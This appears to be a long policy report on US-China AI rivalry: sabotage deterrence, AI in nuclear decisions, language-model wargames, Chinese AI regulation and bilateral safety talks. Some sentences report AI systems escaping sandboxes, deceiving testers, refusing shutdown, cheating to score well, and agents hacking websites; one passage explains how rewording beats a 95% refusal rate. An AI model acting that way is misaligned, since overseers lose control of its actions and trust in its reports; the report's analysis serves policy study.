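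Sabotage that succeeds only some of the time is a weak deterrent when a state places a very high value on winning the AI race. Suppose a state values being first at 100 and its project costs 5. If being sabotaged means losing only the project, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds at least 95% of the time. If sabotage succeeds 70% of the time, racing returns 30 on average for a cost of 5, so rivals would have to threaten further punishment worth at least 25 to deter it. That would mean threatening power stations, ports or cities rather than just computers, which could start a war. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues make the related point that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to halt.

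Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still help, because a state determined to race would have to spend money defending its project, and its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. Constant sabotage might also slow both sides and leave more time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges this benefit but expects any such regime to be temporary.

That paper also questions the fourth premise, because MAIM works only if the people who matter already believe in it, and some of them may not know about it. Covert attacks make this harder. Training runs often fail on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for a saboteur, but an attack will not deter a company that mistakes it for a software bug. The company could also mistake a bug for an attack and persuade its government to retaliate.

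Rehman and colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence about its rivals might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since states would be tempted to sabotage each other even if nobody had named the strategy. But they also argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and a Chinese leader who accepted this could use it to justify attacking American companies. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Such a country would also have little AI of its own to lose if its rivals retaliated.

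MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen states threaten or sabotage AI projects to stop progress. Secret attacks may have gone unnoticed, or governments may not believe that anyone is close to a decisive advantage. If the second explanation is right, MAIM does not yet describe how the United States and China behave.

### How AI could distort military decisions

Armed forces are adopting AI to sort intelligence, identify targets and suggest plans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before its opponents. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations.

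Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's judgement without checking it properly. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members, after the battery's computer classified the jet as a hostile missile. The operators had about a minute to decide. In a 2024 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. Brief training could therefore make some officers worse at judging an AI system's advice.

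Over-reliance would be most dangerous with a warning of nuclear attack. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real then depends mostly on how likely an attack was to begin with:

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One in a million | about 1% |
| One in 100 | about 99% |

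A leader who wrongly thought the chance of an attack was one in 100, perhaps because another AI system had forecast war, would be almost certain that a false alarm was real. Several systems trained on the same data could make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a missile alarm to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles than the few it showed.

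AI could give leaders more time to think if it analysed a warning in one minute instead of ten. They would lose that extra time if each side acted nine minutes sooner, and each might feel pressed to do so if it expected the same of the other. China's early-warning system reportedly already alerts commanders within minutes, so most of the remaining time is for human judgement.

AI could also threaten nuclear forces and the systems that control them. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) explains that mutual destruction deters only if each side is sure that enough of both arsenals would survive a first strike. Better analysis of satellite and sonar data might reveal mobile missiles and submarines, and better hacking tools might cut a leader's link to them. A government that feared either would have reason to fire early, or to let local commanders or machines launch without orders. It might also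 see automation as a bargaining advantage, since experiments suggest people find a nuclear threat more believable when humans have less power to call it off.

These dangers remain even if no state lets AI launch nuclear weapons, because the humans who make the decision may still act on an AI's assessment. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear powers, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will decide on nuclear use.

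### Wargames with language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested what language models would advise by having each of five models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The models could choose actions such as trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most models occasionally took a violent or nuclear action.

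The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national-security experts, who played in teams. The models and the experts played the same fictional US-China crisis, which had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario. They also had trouble portraying differences between people, so they would be a poor guide to how a particular opponent might act.

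In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one, and told only that player.

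Each model filled 14 of the 42 seats, since it played 12 games against rivals and both sides of one against itself. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

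Only Gemini chose all-out war on purpose. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident, although it had already chosen a wide nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six seats it played in games without a deadline and in all eight it played in games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a buyer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

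Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and Scale AI, tested models with short questions instead of long games. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied which country the model was advising and how they described the danger. They put every version to eight American and Chinese models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. No model recommended using them in 2% or more of its answers.

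Asking a model the same question five times often produced different answers. All five agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency didn't guarantee restraint. A model's nationality was a poor guide to its advice, since the Chinese models were at both extremes. GLM and DeepSeek were the most likely to make nuclear threats, while ERNIE was the least likely to choose a nuclear option.

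### What simulated crises can show

Payne's models used nuclear weapons in most games, while those of Jensen and colleagues almost never recommended using them. Some of this difference arises because Payne's models had many chances to use them. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of nuclear use each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, of 16-turn games. The rest is probably because each side reacts to the other, accidents happened in 86% of games, and a player who gives way can lose everything.

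The wording of a task also affects how readily models recommend escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Some recommended a strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more after a prompt that emphasized coercion and much less after one that emphasized norms. Writing a military system's instructions may influence its advice as much as training the model does.

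These rates don't estimate the probability of nuclear war. The models face no consequences and may respond as if the crisis were fiction. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave human experts the same task, so their experiments don't show whether people would have been more careful. People also used nuclear weapons in some of the CSIS games on Taiwan. The experiments are more useful for finding faults that a military should check for before it buys a system, such as advice that changes when nothing important has changed.

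Games between language models also leave out the officer who reads the advice, so they cannot test automation bias directly. A more useful experiment would give military staffs the same crisis, randomly assign them good AI advice, deliberately bad AI advice or none, and measure how often they caught the errors and how fast they decided. The players would still not be real leaders.

### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

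American and Chinese leaders have twice said that humans should stay in control of military AI. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment was narrow and had no means of enforcement, but it clearly identified the decision it covered.

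After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent described a wider understanding in a television interview. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [AI] makes" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

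| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or "major military actions" |
| Role of humans | Control | Involvement |
| Source | Both governments' published accounts | Bessent's interview |

VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes the 2026 understanding. China's account is broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This was a proposal by Xi, and it does not show that he accepted a specific rule about military operations.

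Bessent's two phrases would also have very different effects. A ban on AI making "any" military decision without a human would rule out the automatic defences that warships use against incoming missiles, which neither navy is likely to give up. A rule about "major military actions" could allow them, but TechRadar pointed out that the governments still have to decide what counts as major and how much human participation is enough. A blockade of Taiwan presumably counts as major, but it is less clear whether a cyberattack that shuts down a rival's data centre does, even though MAIM relies on that kind of attack.

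"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who approves a hundred targets from a computer's list in ten minutes is involved in the decision, but may not have time to find a mistake. A better rule would specify what a person must be able to check before an attack, and how long they must have to check it. Liao says there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and wants people to work them out in advance.

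## How China regulates and researches AI risk

Chinese companies will follow any agreement between Trump and Xi on keeping AI under human control only if Chinese regulators make them. Those regulators have power over companies because a company needs official clearance before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public. But most of the binding rules cover what chatbots tell people, and most official guidance on catastrophic risk is not binding.

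### How a rule is made and enforced

China has no general AI law. Its rules on particular uses of AI usually pass through four stages:

1. The Party leadership names a concern. In December 2020, for example, a Central Committee plan called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.
2. A regulator, usually the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), publishes a draft, takes comments and issues the final rule, often with other ministries.
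3. A standards committee turns the rule's general terms into tests. The main one is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.
4. Companies test their own products and file the results with the CAC, which can refuse them.

The 2023 measures on generative AI show that the order can vary. The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Under the draft, companies had to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and had three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. Later that month the Politburo called for attention to AI and for both innovation and risk prevention. In July the CAC and six other agencies issued a milder final version, which required companies only to take effective steps to improve their data, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted AI not offered to the public in mainland China. The timing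 suggests that the Politburo's statement led the agencies to loosen the rule, though companies and academics had lobbied for the same changes.

Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing. The filing works like a licence rather than a notification, because the company can't launch the service until the CAC approves. The company sends its test results to the CAC's provincial office and lets officials test the model with questions. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services.

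TC260 published the tests in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version has three main thresholds:

- From a bank of at least 2,000 questions, the company draws 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system. This stops companies from playing safe by blocking every sensitive topic.

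Fines come mostly from older laws on cybersecurity and data. Mondaq's *Data Newsletter* describes a draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The amended law also has a clause on AI, but the clause created no new legal duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Losing access to Chinese users would hurt a company like Alibaba far more than the maximum fine, which is small for a company of its size. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI.

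Most of the new activity in 2026 concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. In May, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions, and gives users the final decision. The same month, TC260's AI safety group discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Officials have also begun to draft a mandatory standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world.

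A broader law may follow, since a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research on one. Three groups of legal scholars have published model laws, most recently a group at Nanjing University (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

### Content control and catastrophic risk

| Rule or document | What it asks of companies | Main purpose | Force |
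|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Security assessment and filing before a public launch | Content control | Binding |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Marks on AI-made text, images and sound | Preventing deception | Binding |
| Incident rules, 2025 | Reports of cyber incidents within one to four hours | Cybersecurity | Binding |
| AI companion rules, 2026 | Parental consent for under-14s, no virtual partners for minors | Protecting users | Binding |
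| Agent policy, May 2026 | Means to detect, block and reverse improper actions | Security, including loss of control | Policy, with a mandatory standard in draft |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | Risk grading and safety tests | Everything from ideology to loss of control | Voluntary |

TC260's 2024 document lists 31 risks for companies to test for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The document also advises developers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself, or help with biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

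The pass marks would be too low for questions about weapons anyway. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous questions and each rewording has an independent chance of getting through, someone who tries ten wordings has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one answer. A censor can tolerate an occasional leak because one banned sentence does little harm, but one usable recipe for a pathogen could do a great deal.

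The exemption in the 2023 measures leaves a second gap, because a company doesn't have to file a very capable model that it trains and uses only for its own research. Such a model could still escape control or speed up the company's work on more dangerous models.

Still, China could also use its content-control system to test whether models could help with pathogens or cyber attacks. Officials already test models before release, and companies are used to waiting for the results. Extending these tests would be much easier than building such a system from nothing, as an American regulator would have to. The staff would need different skills, however, because finding out whether a model can help a trained biologist is much harder than spotting a banned slogan.

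### What the safety frameworks contain

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* compares the first two. In 2024 TC260 wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, TC260 added that this loss of control could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the framework's aims include the long-term survival of humanity (China Daily (2025)).

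Framework 2.0 also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. TC260 was concerned that models learn the basic theory of CBRN weapons from their training data and, together with search tools, could give extremists the knowledge to build them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this addition and a new method for grading risks as significant changes from the first version. The grade depends on where a system is used, how capable it is and how many people use it.

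TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* replaced that version on 14 September 2026. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of its development might escape human control. An appendix covers AI agents. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis, companies should give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, have a person approve high-risk actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. The new version also discusses models that have deceived their testers or refused to shut down.

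None of these frameworks is law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that version 3.0 is a yardstick regulators can hold companies to (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). That gives companies some reason to comply, especially if they expect the advice to become a binding standard. A CAC official admitted at the launch that China still lacks regular professional testing of models' safeguards (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)), which leaves regulators with few measurements to judge companies by.

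### Safety institutions and research

When Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, China had no obvious counterpart. The China AI Safety and Development Association took that role in February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025)). It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). It gives foreign governments a Chinese body to talk to, but it has no power to demand access to a company's models, so it can't promise much on behalf of Chinese companies.

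In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They agreed to set up safety teams, test models before release and study frontier risks. They promised less than the 16 companies from several countries that had made commitments in Seoul that May. The Seoul signatories, among them China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to define which risks would be severe enough that they would not develop or release a model posing them.

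In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed two thresholds for each type of AI risk in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses the red line should not be released or developed further until its developers have reduced the risk. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line on persuasion, and the testers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it on biological and chemical risks.

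The risks have probably grown since. Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that tests leading models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. In August, the newsletter reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

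Chinese research on AI safety has grown too. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, with 11 research groups writing a substantial share of them. The 2025 edition put the average at about 26 a month for the year to May 2025. These counts depend on what Concordia classes as frontier safety, and they don't show whether companies use the results. Chinese scientists are also prominent in international work. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists 14 steering committee members, five of whom, counting Tse, work at Chinese institutions.

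Much of this evidence comes from Concordia, which helped write the risk framework, tests the models and publishes the counts. Concordia knows the field better than almost anyone writing in English, but a second source would strengthen the evidence.

### Whether developers test for dangerous capabilities

The best recent example of restraint is Z.ai's decision in August 2026 to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay was short, and by October Epoch AI had ranked GLM-5.3 among other open-weight models. But released weights can't be recalled, so even a few weeks' delay helps by giving defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the model.

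Z.ai was also advertising the ability it considered dangerous. It claimed that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark (Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026)). It also claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Cyber skill is useful to customers, so a company has commercial reasons to measure it and publish the results. Skill at designing pathogens would mostly bring bad publicity, so published tests for it are a better sign that a company is concerned about catastrophe.

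Other companies have taken smaller steps. Concordia's October newsletters mention a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on offensive cyber use of Moonshot's Kimi models, and work at DeepSeek on agents that cheat to score well.

Outside tests have produced less favorable results. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 much further behind the best American models in safety than in capability. A state-affiliated Chinese think tank tested coding models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against use in cyber attacks (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, a closed test environment, at the UK's AI Security Institute, though American models have also escaped from test environments.

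CAICT runs its own safety evaluations, but registration is voluntary (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), so a developer that expects bad results can skip them. One company's caution also doesn't protect people from other companies' models, and *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight models.

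### China's international programme

At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found detailed safety proposals in the plan but no clear account of who would carry them out.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai and had not yet settled its leadership. Chinese media said Beijing had formed AI partnerships with "28 nations" that month. These are probably the original signatories other than China.

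The 29 founding members of WAICO, a Shanghai-based AI governance body, include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). None of these five has a developer near the frontier, so WAICO can't do much about frontier risk unless it changes what Chinese companies do. It mostly offers members help with using AI, including 5,000 training places for developing countries (CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026)). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* identifies access to Chinese models as the main benefit. This gives Beijing a diplomatic reason to keep releasing model weights, even if its regulators come to think some of them are too dangerous.

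China also says it wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI, yet WAICO is outside the UN system. The UN secretary-general attended the signing, so Beijing may see WAICO and the UN as complementary. WAICO is a rival bloc in the view of the US government, which by August was reportedly drafting White House plans to press countries not to join.

### How serious the concern is

The case that Chinese concern is real rests partly on statements by senior officials. Xi mentioned loss of control at the 2026 conference in Shanghai, after a broader warning about future technologies in January. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* identified the Shanghai remark as his first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. In September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. The frameworks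 are also written for Chinese companies, which suggests they are not purely a diplomatic gesture.

Sceptics can point to the same documents. Framework 3.0 calls innovation the "first priority" and lists AI that escapes control alongside threats to ideological security and supply cuts caused by foreign export controls. The think tank that tested coding models acknowledged the risk of loss of control from AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely soon. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories treat safety largely as compliance and that regulators care more about content than catastrophe. When American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, *China Daily* dismissed it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance (CNA).

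The timing of Framework 3.0 gives the sceptical reading less support than it seems to. TC260 released it ten days before Xi met Trump, which could suggest that it was meant for the summit, but the first two versions also came out during the national cybersecurity week in September, when no such summit was due.

Real concern and self-interest can also go together. Kendra Schaefer argues in *Trivium China Weekly Recap* that tighter rules and slower releases make sense if Beijing expects a contest lasting a decade, because it would not need to win this year. There is good evidence that Chinese officials worry about cyber attacks and unreliable agents, but much less that they would give up growth to prevent a loss of control that threatened humanity. DigiChina's contributors were also unsure whether Xi meant the kind of misaligned AI that safety researchers fear.

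More speeches would do little to show whether Beijing's concern about AI risk is real, because Beijing would make them either way. A decision that went against its other interests would be more informative. Suppose someone is 50% confident that the concern is real, and thinks regulators are five times as likely to block a leading Chinese model over biological risk if it is than if it isn't. If regulators then blocked one, that person's confidence should rise to 83%.

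The text of the mandatory agent standard will provide further evidence. It would support the first reading if it required tests for dangerous capabilities, set limits beyond which a model could not be released, and covered models that companies use only internally. It would favour the sceptics' view if it mainly required agents to keep logs and avoid banned content. Researchers could also compare the staff and money the CAC assigns to testing for weapons and loss of control with what it assigns to content.

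China's new export controls on AI may provide evidence of its motives sooner. Concordia analysed the controls in late October 2026 and concluded that they do not end open-weight releases. If officials use them to hold back models that are good at cyber attacks or weapons design, safety is a plausible motive. If officials mostly use them to protect commercially valuable methods, regardless of how dangerous those methods are, the controls are better evidence of competition.

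## What official and unofficial talks have achieved

A government can also learn how seriously its rival takes AI risk by talking to it, and it can let its experts talk before its officials do. American and Chinese specialists have met regularly to discuss AI and security since 2019. The two governments held their first talks on AI in 2024. In September 2026 the governments agreed to set up an incident channel, through which each can warn the other of serious AI incidents, but neither has publicly shown that the channel works.

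### How expert talks are supposed to work

Supporters of unofficial talks hope that they will work in four steps:

1. The participants agree on what their words mean.
2. They try out proposals that an official couldn't raise without seeming to commit a government.
3. They get to know people on the other side whom they can call later.
4. Officials take up a proposal, or participants go into government and bring it with them.

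Two governments could sign a promise to prevent "loss of control" of AI and mean different things by it. Specialists who read Xi's July 2026 remark about loss of control could not tell whether he meant AI that resists its makers or something milder.

The fourth step determines whether the talks matter, but outsiders can rarely observe it. Officials seldom credit an outsider with an idea, and they often hear the same idea from several sources.

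### The Pugwash conferences

The usual precedent is the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. The first brought together 22 scientists from ten countries in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. Three of them were Soviet and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, was Chinese. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the American bomb project, helped run the conferences for decades and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

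Pugwash visibly affected the negotiations for a nuclear test ban. In 1962, American and Soviet participants suggested putting sealed automatic earthquake sensors on Soviet soil, which could help detect underground tests with fewer foreign inspectors. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three sensor stations. But the 1963 treaty didn't cover underground tests, so nobody needed the sensors.

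The limits on missile defences are a more important case. At a 1964 Pugwash meeting in India, two Americans, the engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get past the other's defences. The Soviet participants disagreed, and Premier Kosygin rejected the same argument from American leaders in 1967. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet sources, argues that contacts between scientists helped change Soviet policy. But missile defences were also expensive and unreliable, which might have been enough to persuade Soviet leaders.

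There is good evidence that ideas passed from one side to the other at the Pugwash conferences, and fair evidence that some of them affected Soviet positions. The evidence that any treaty would have failed without the conferences is poor. Much of it comes from participants, and historians have less reason to write about meetings that had no effect.

Pugwash is also mainly a Soviet-American precedent, since Chinese scientists did not take part between the early 1960s and the mid-1980s. Some Soviet participants were senior members of the state's scientific establishment and had access to the country's leaders. In AI, companies have much of the knowledge, so a dialogue among professors and retired officials may leave out the people who decide what to build.

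### Expert dialogues on AI

The best-known meetings of scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, were among the signers of the first statement. Geoffrey Hinton joined them for the second. Bengio, Hinton and Yao have all won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

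| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, and at least a third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements between states on AI emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that others can verify, and investment in AI that is safe by design |

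The Beijing statement is the most specific. Under its red lines, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help someone build weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious losses;
- consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

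The signatories had no way to enforce any of this. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Whether that crossed the fourth line depends on how serious the losses were, and a regulator would have to define what counts as serious.

It is hard to show that the dialogues influenced governments. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, but Chinese regulators had already been writing AI rules for years. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 risk framework also uses "red lines", and its co-author Concordia AI helped organise the scientists' Shanghai meeting. This overlap makes it plausible that the dialogues influenced the framework, but both could also reflect what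 the same people already believed.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began talks on AI and national security in October 2019. The participants include former officials and military officers, so the talks focus more on weapons and crises than the scientists' statements do. In 2020, Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, published companion essays on how the two countries could reduce the military risks of AI. The two institutions later published a glossary of AI terms as a first step toward reducing these risks.

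Unofficial talks are most likely to have influenced the November 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, a subject that experts from both countries had discussed for years. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment in 2022, so American officials didn't need the experts to suggest it. But the talks may have made Chinese officials more comfortable with the idea. To test this, researchers would have to interview the people who drafted China's position and compare early drafts with the experts' texts.

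Companies have also joined private talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. People who build AI systems took part, but outsiders know even less about what the meetings achieved.

### From California to Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and announced no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Each side published its own account, and both called the talks constructive.

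By later accounts, the American participants were disappointed because they had wanted a technical discussion of AI risk. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, supported by the science ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, as it had seen climate talks. The Chinese side objected strongly to American restrictions on chips, while the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI.

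The two governments also disagreed about who should make global rules. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role, and the United States did not endorse that. Still, in 2024 each country co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. Both resolutions were non-binding, so supporting them required little of either country.

That August, the governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but they did not do so before Biden left office in January 2025. The Trump administration then focused on chip controls and showed little interest in safety talks for more than a year.

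Some websites describe a US-China "accord" on AI safety from February 2026. No known government statement confirms it, and later events make it unlikely. In May, China announced only that the two sides had agreed to start a dialogue. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under Trump.

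### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said they had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (South China Morning Post, 2026). The White House had not formally announced this, so for a while the best American evidence was what Trump and Bessent had said on television.

Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them while competing. Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. This aim is narrower than preventing loss of control and easier for rivals to share, because neither government wants criminals to have such models. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise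 of the new channels uncertain.

In September, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Chinese officials, and the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and an agreement to establish an incident channel.

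At the White House, Xi also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other (Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*). The United States has not accepted that broader aim, since its export controls exist to guard against China. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

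### Comparing the two texts

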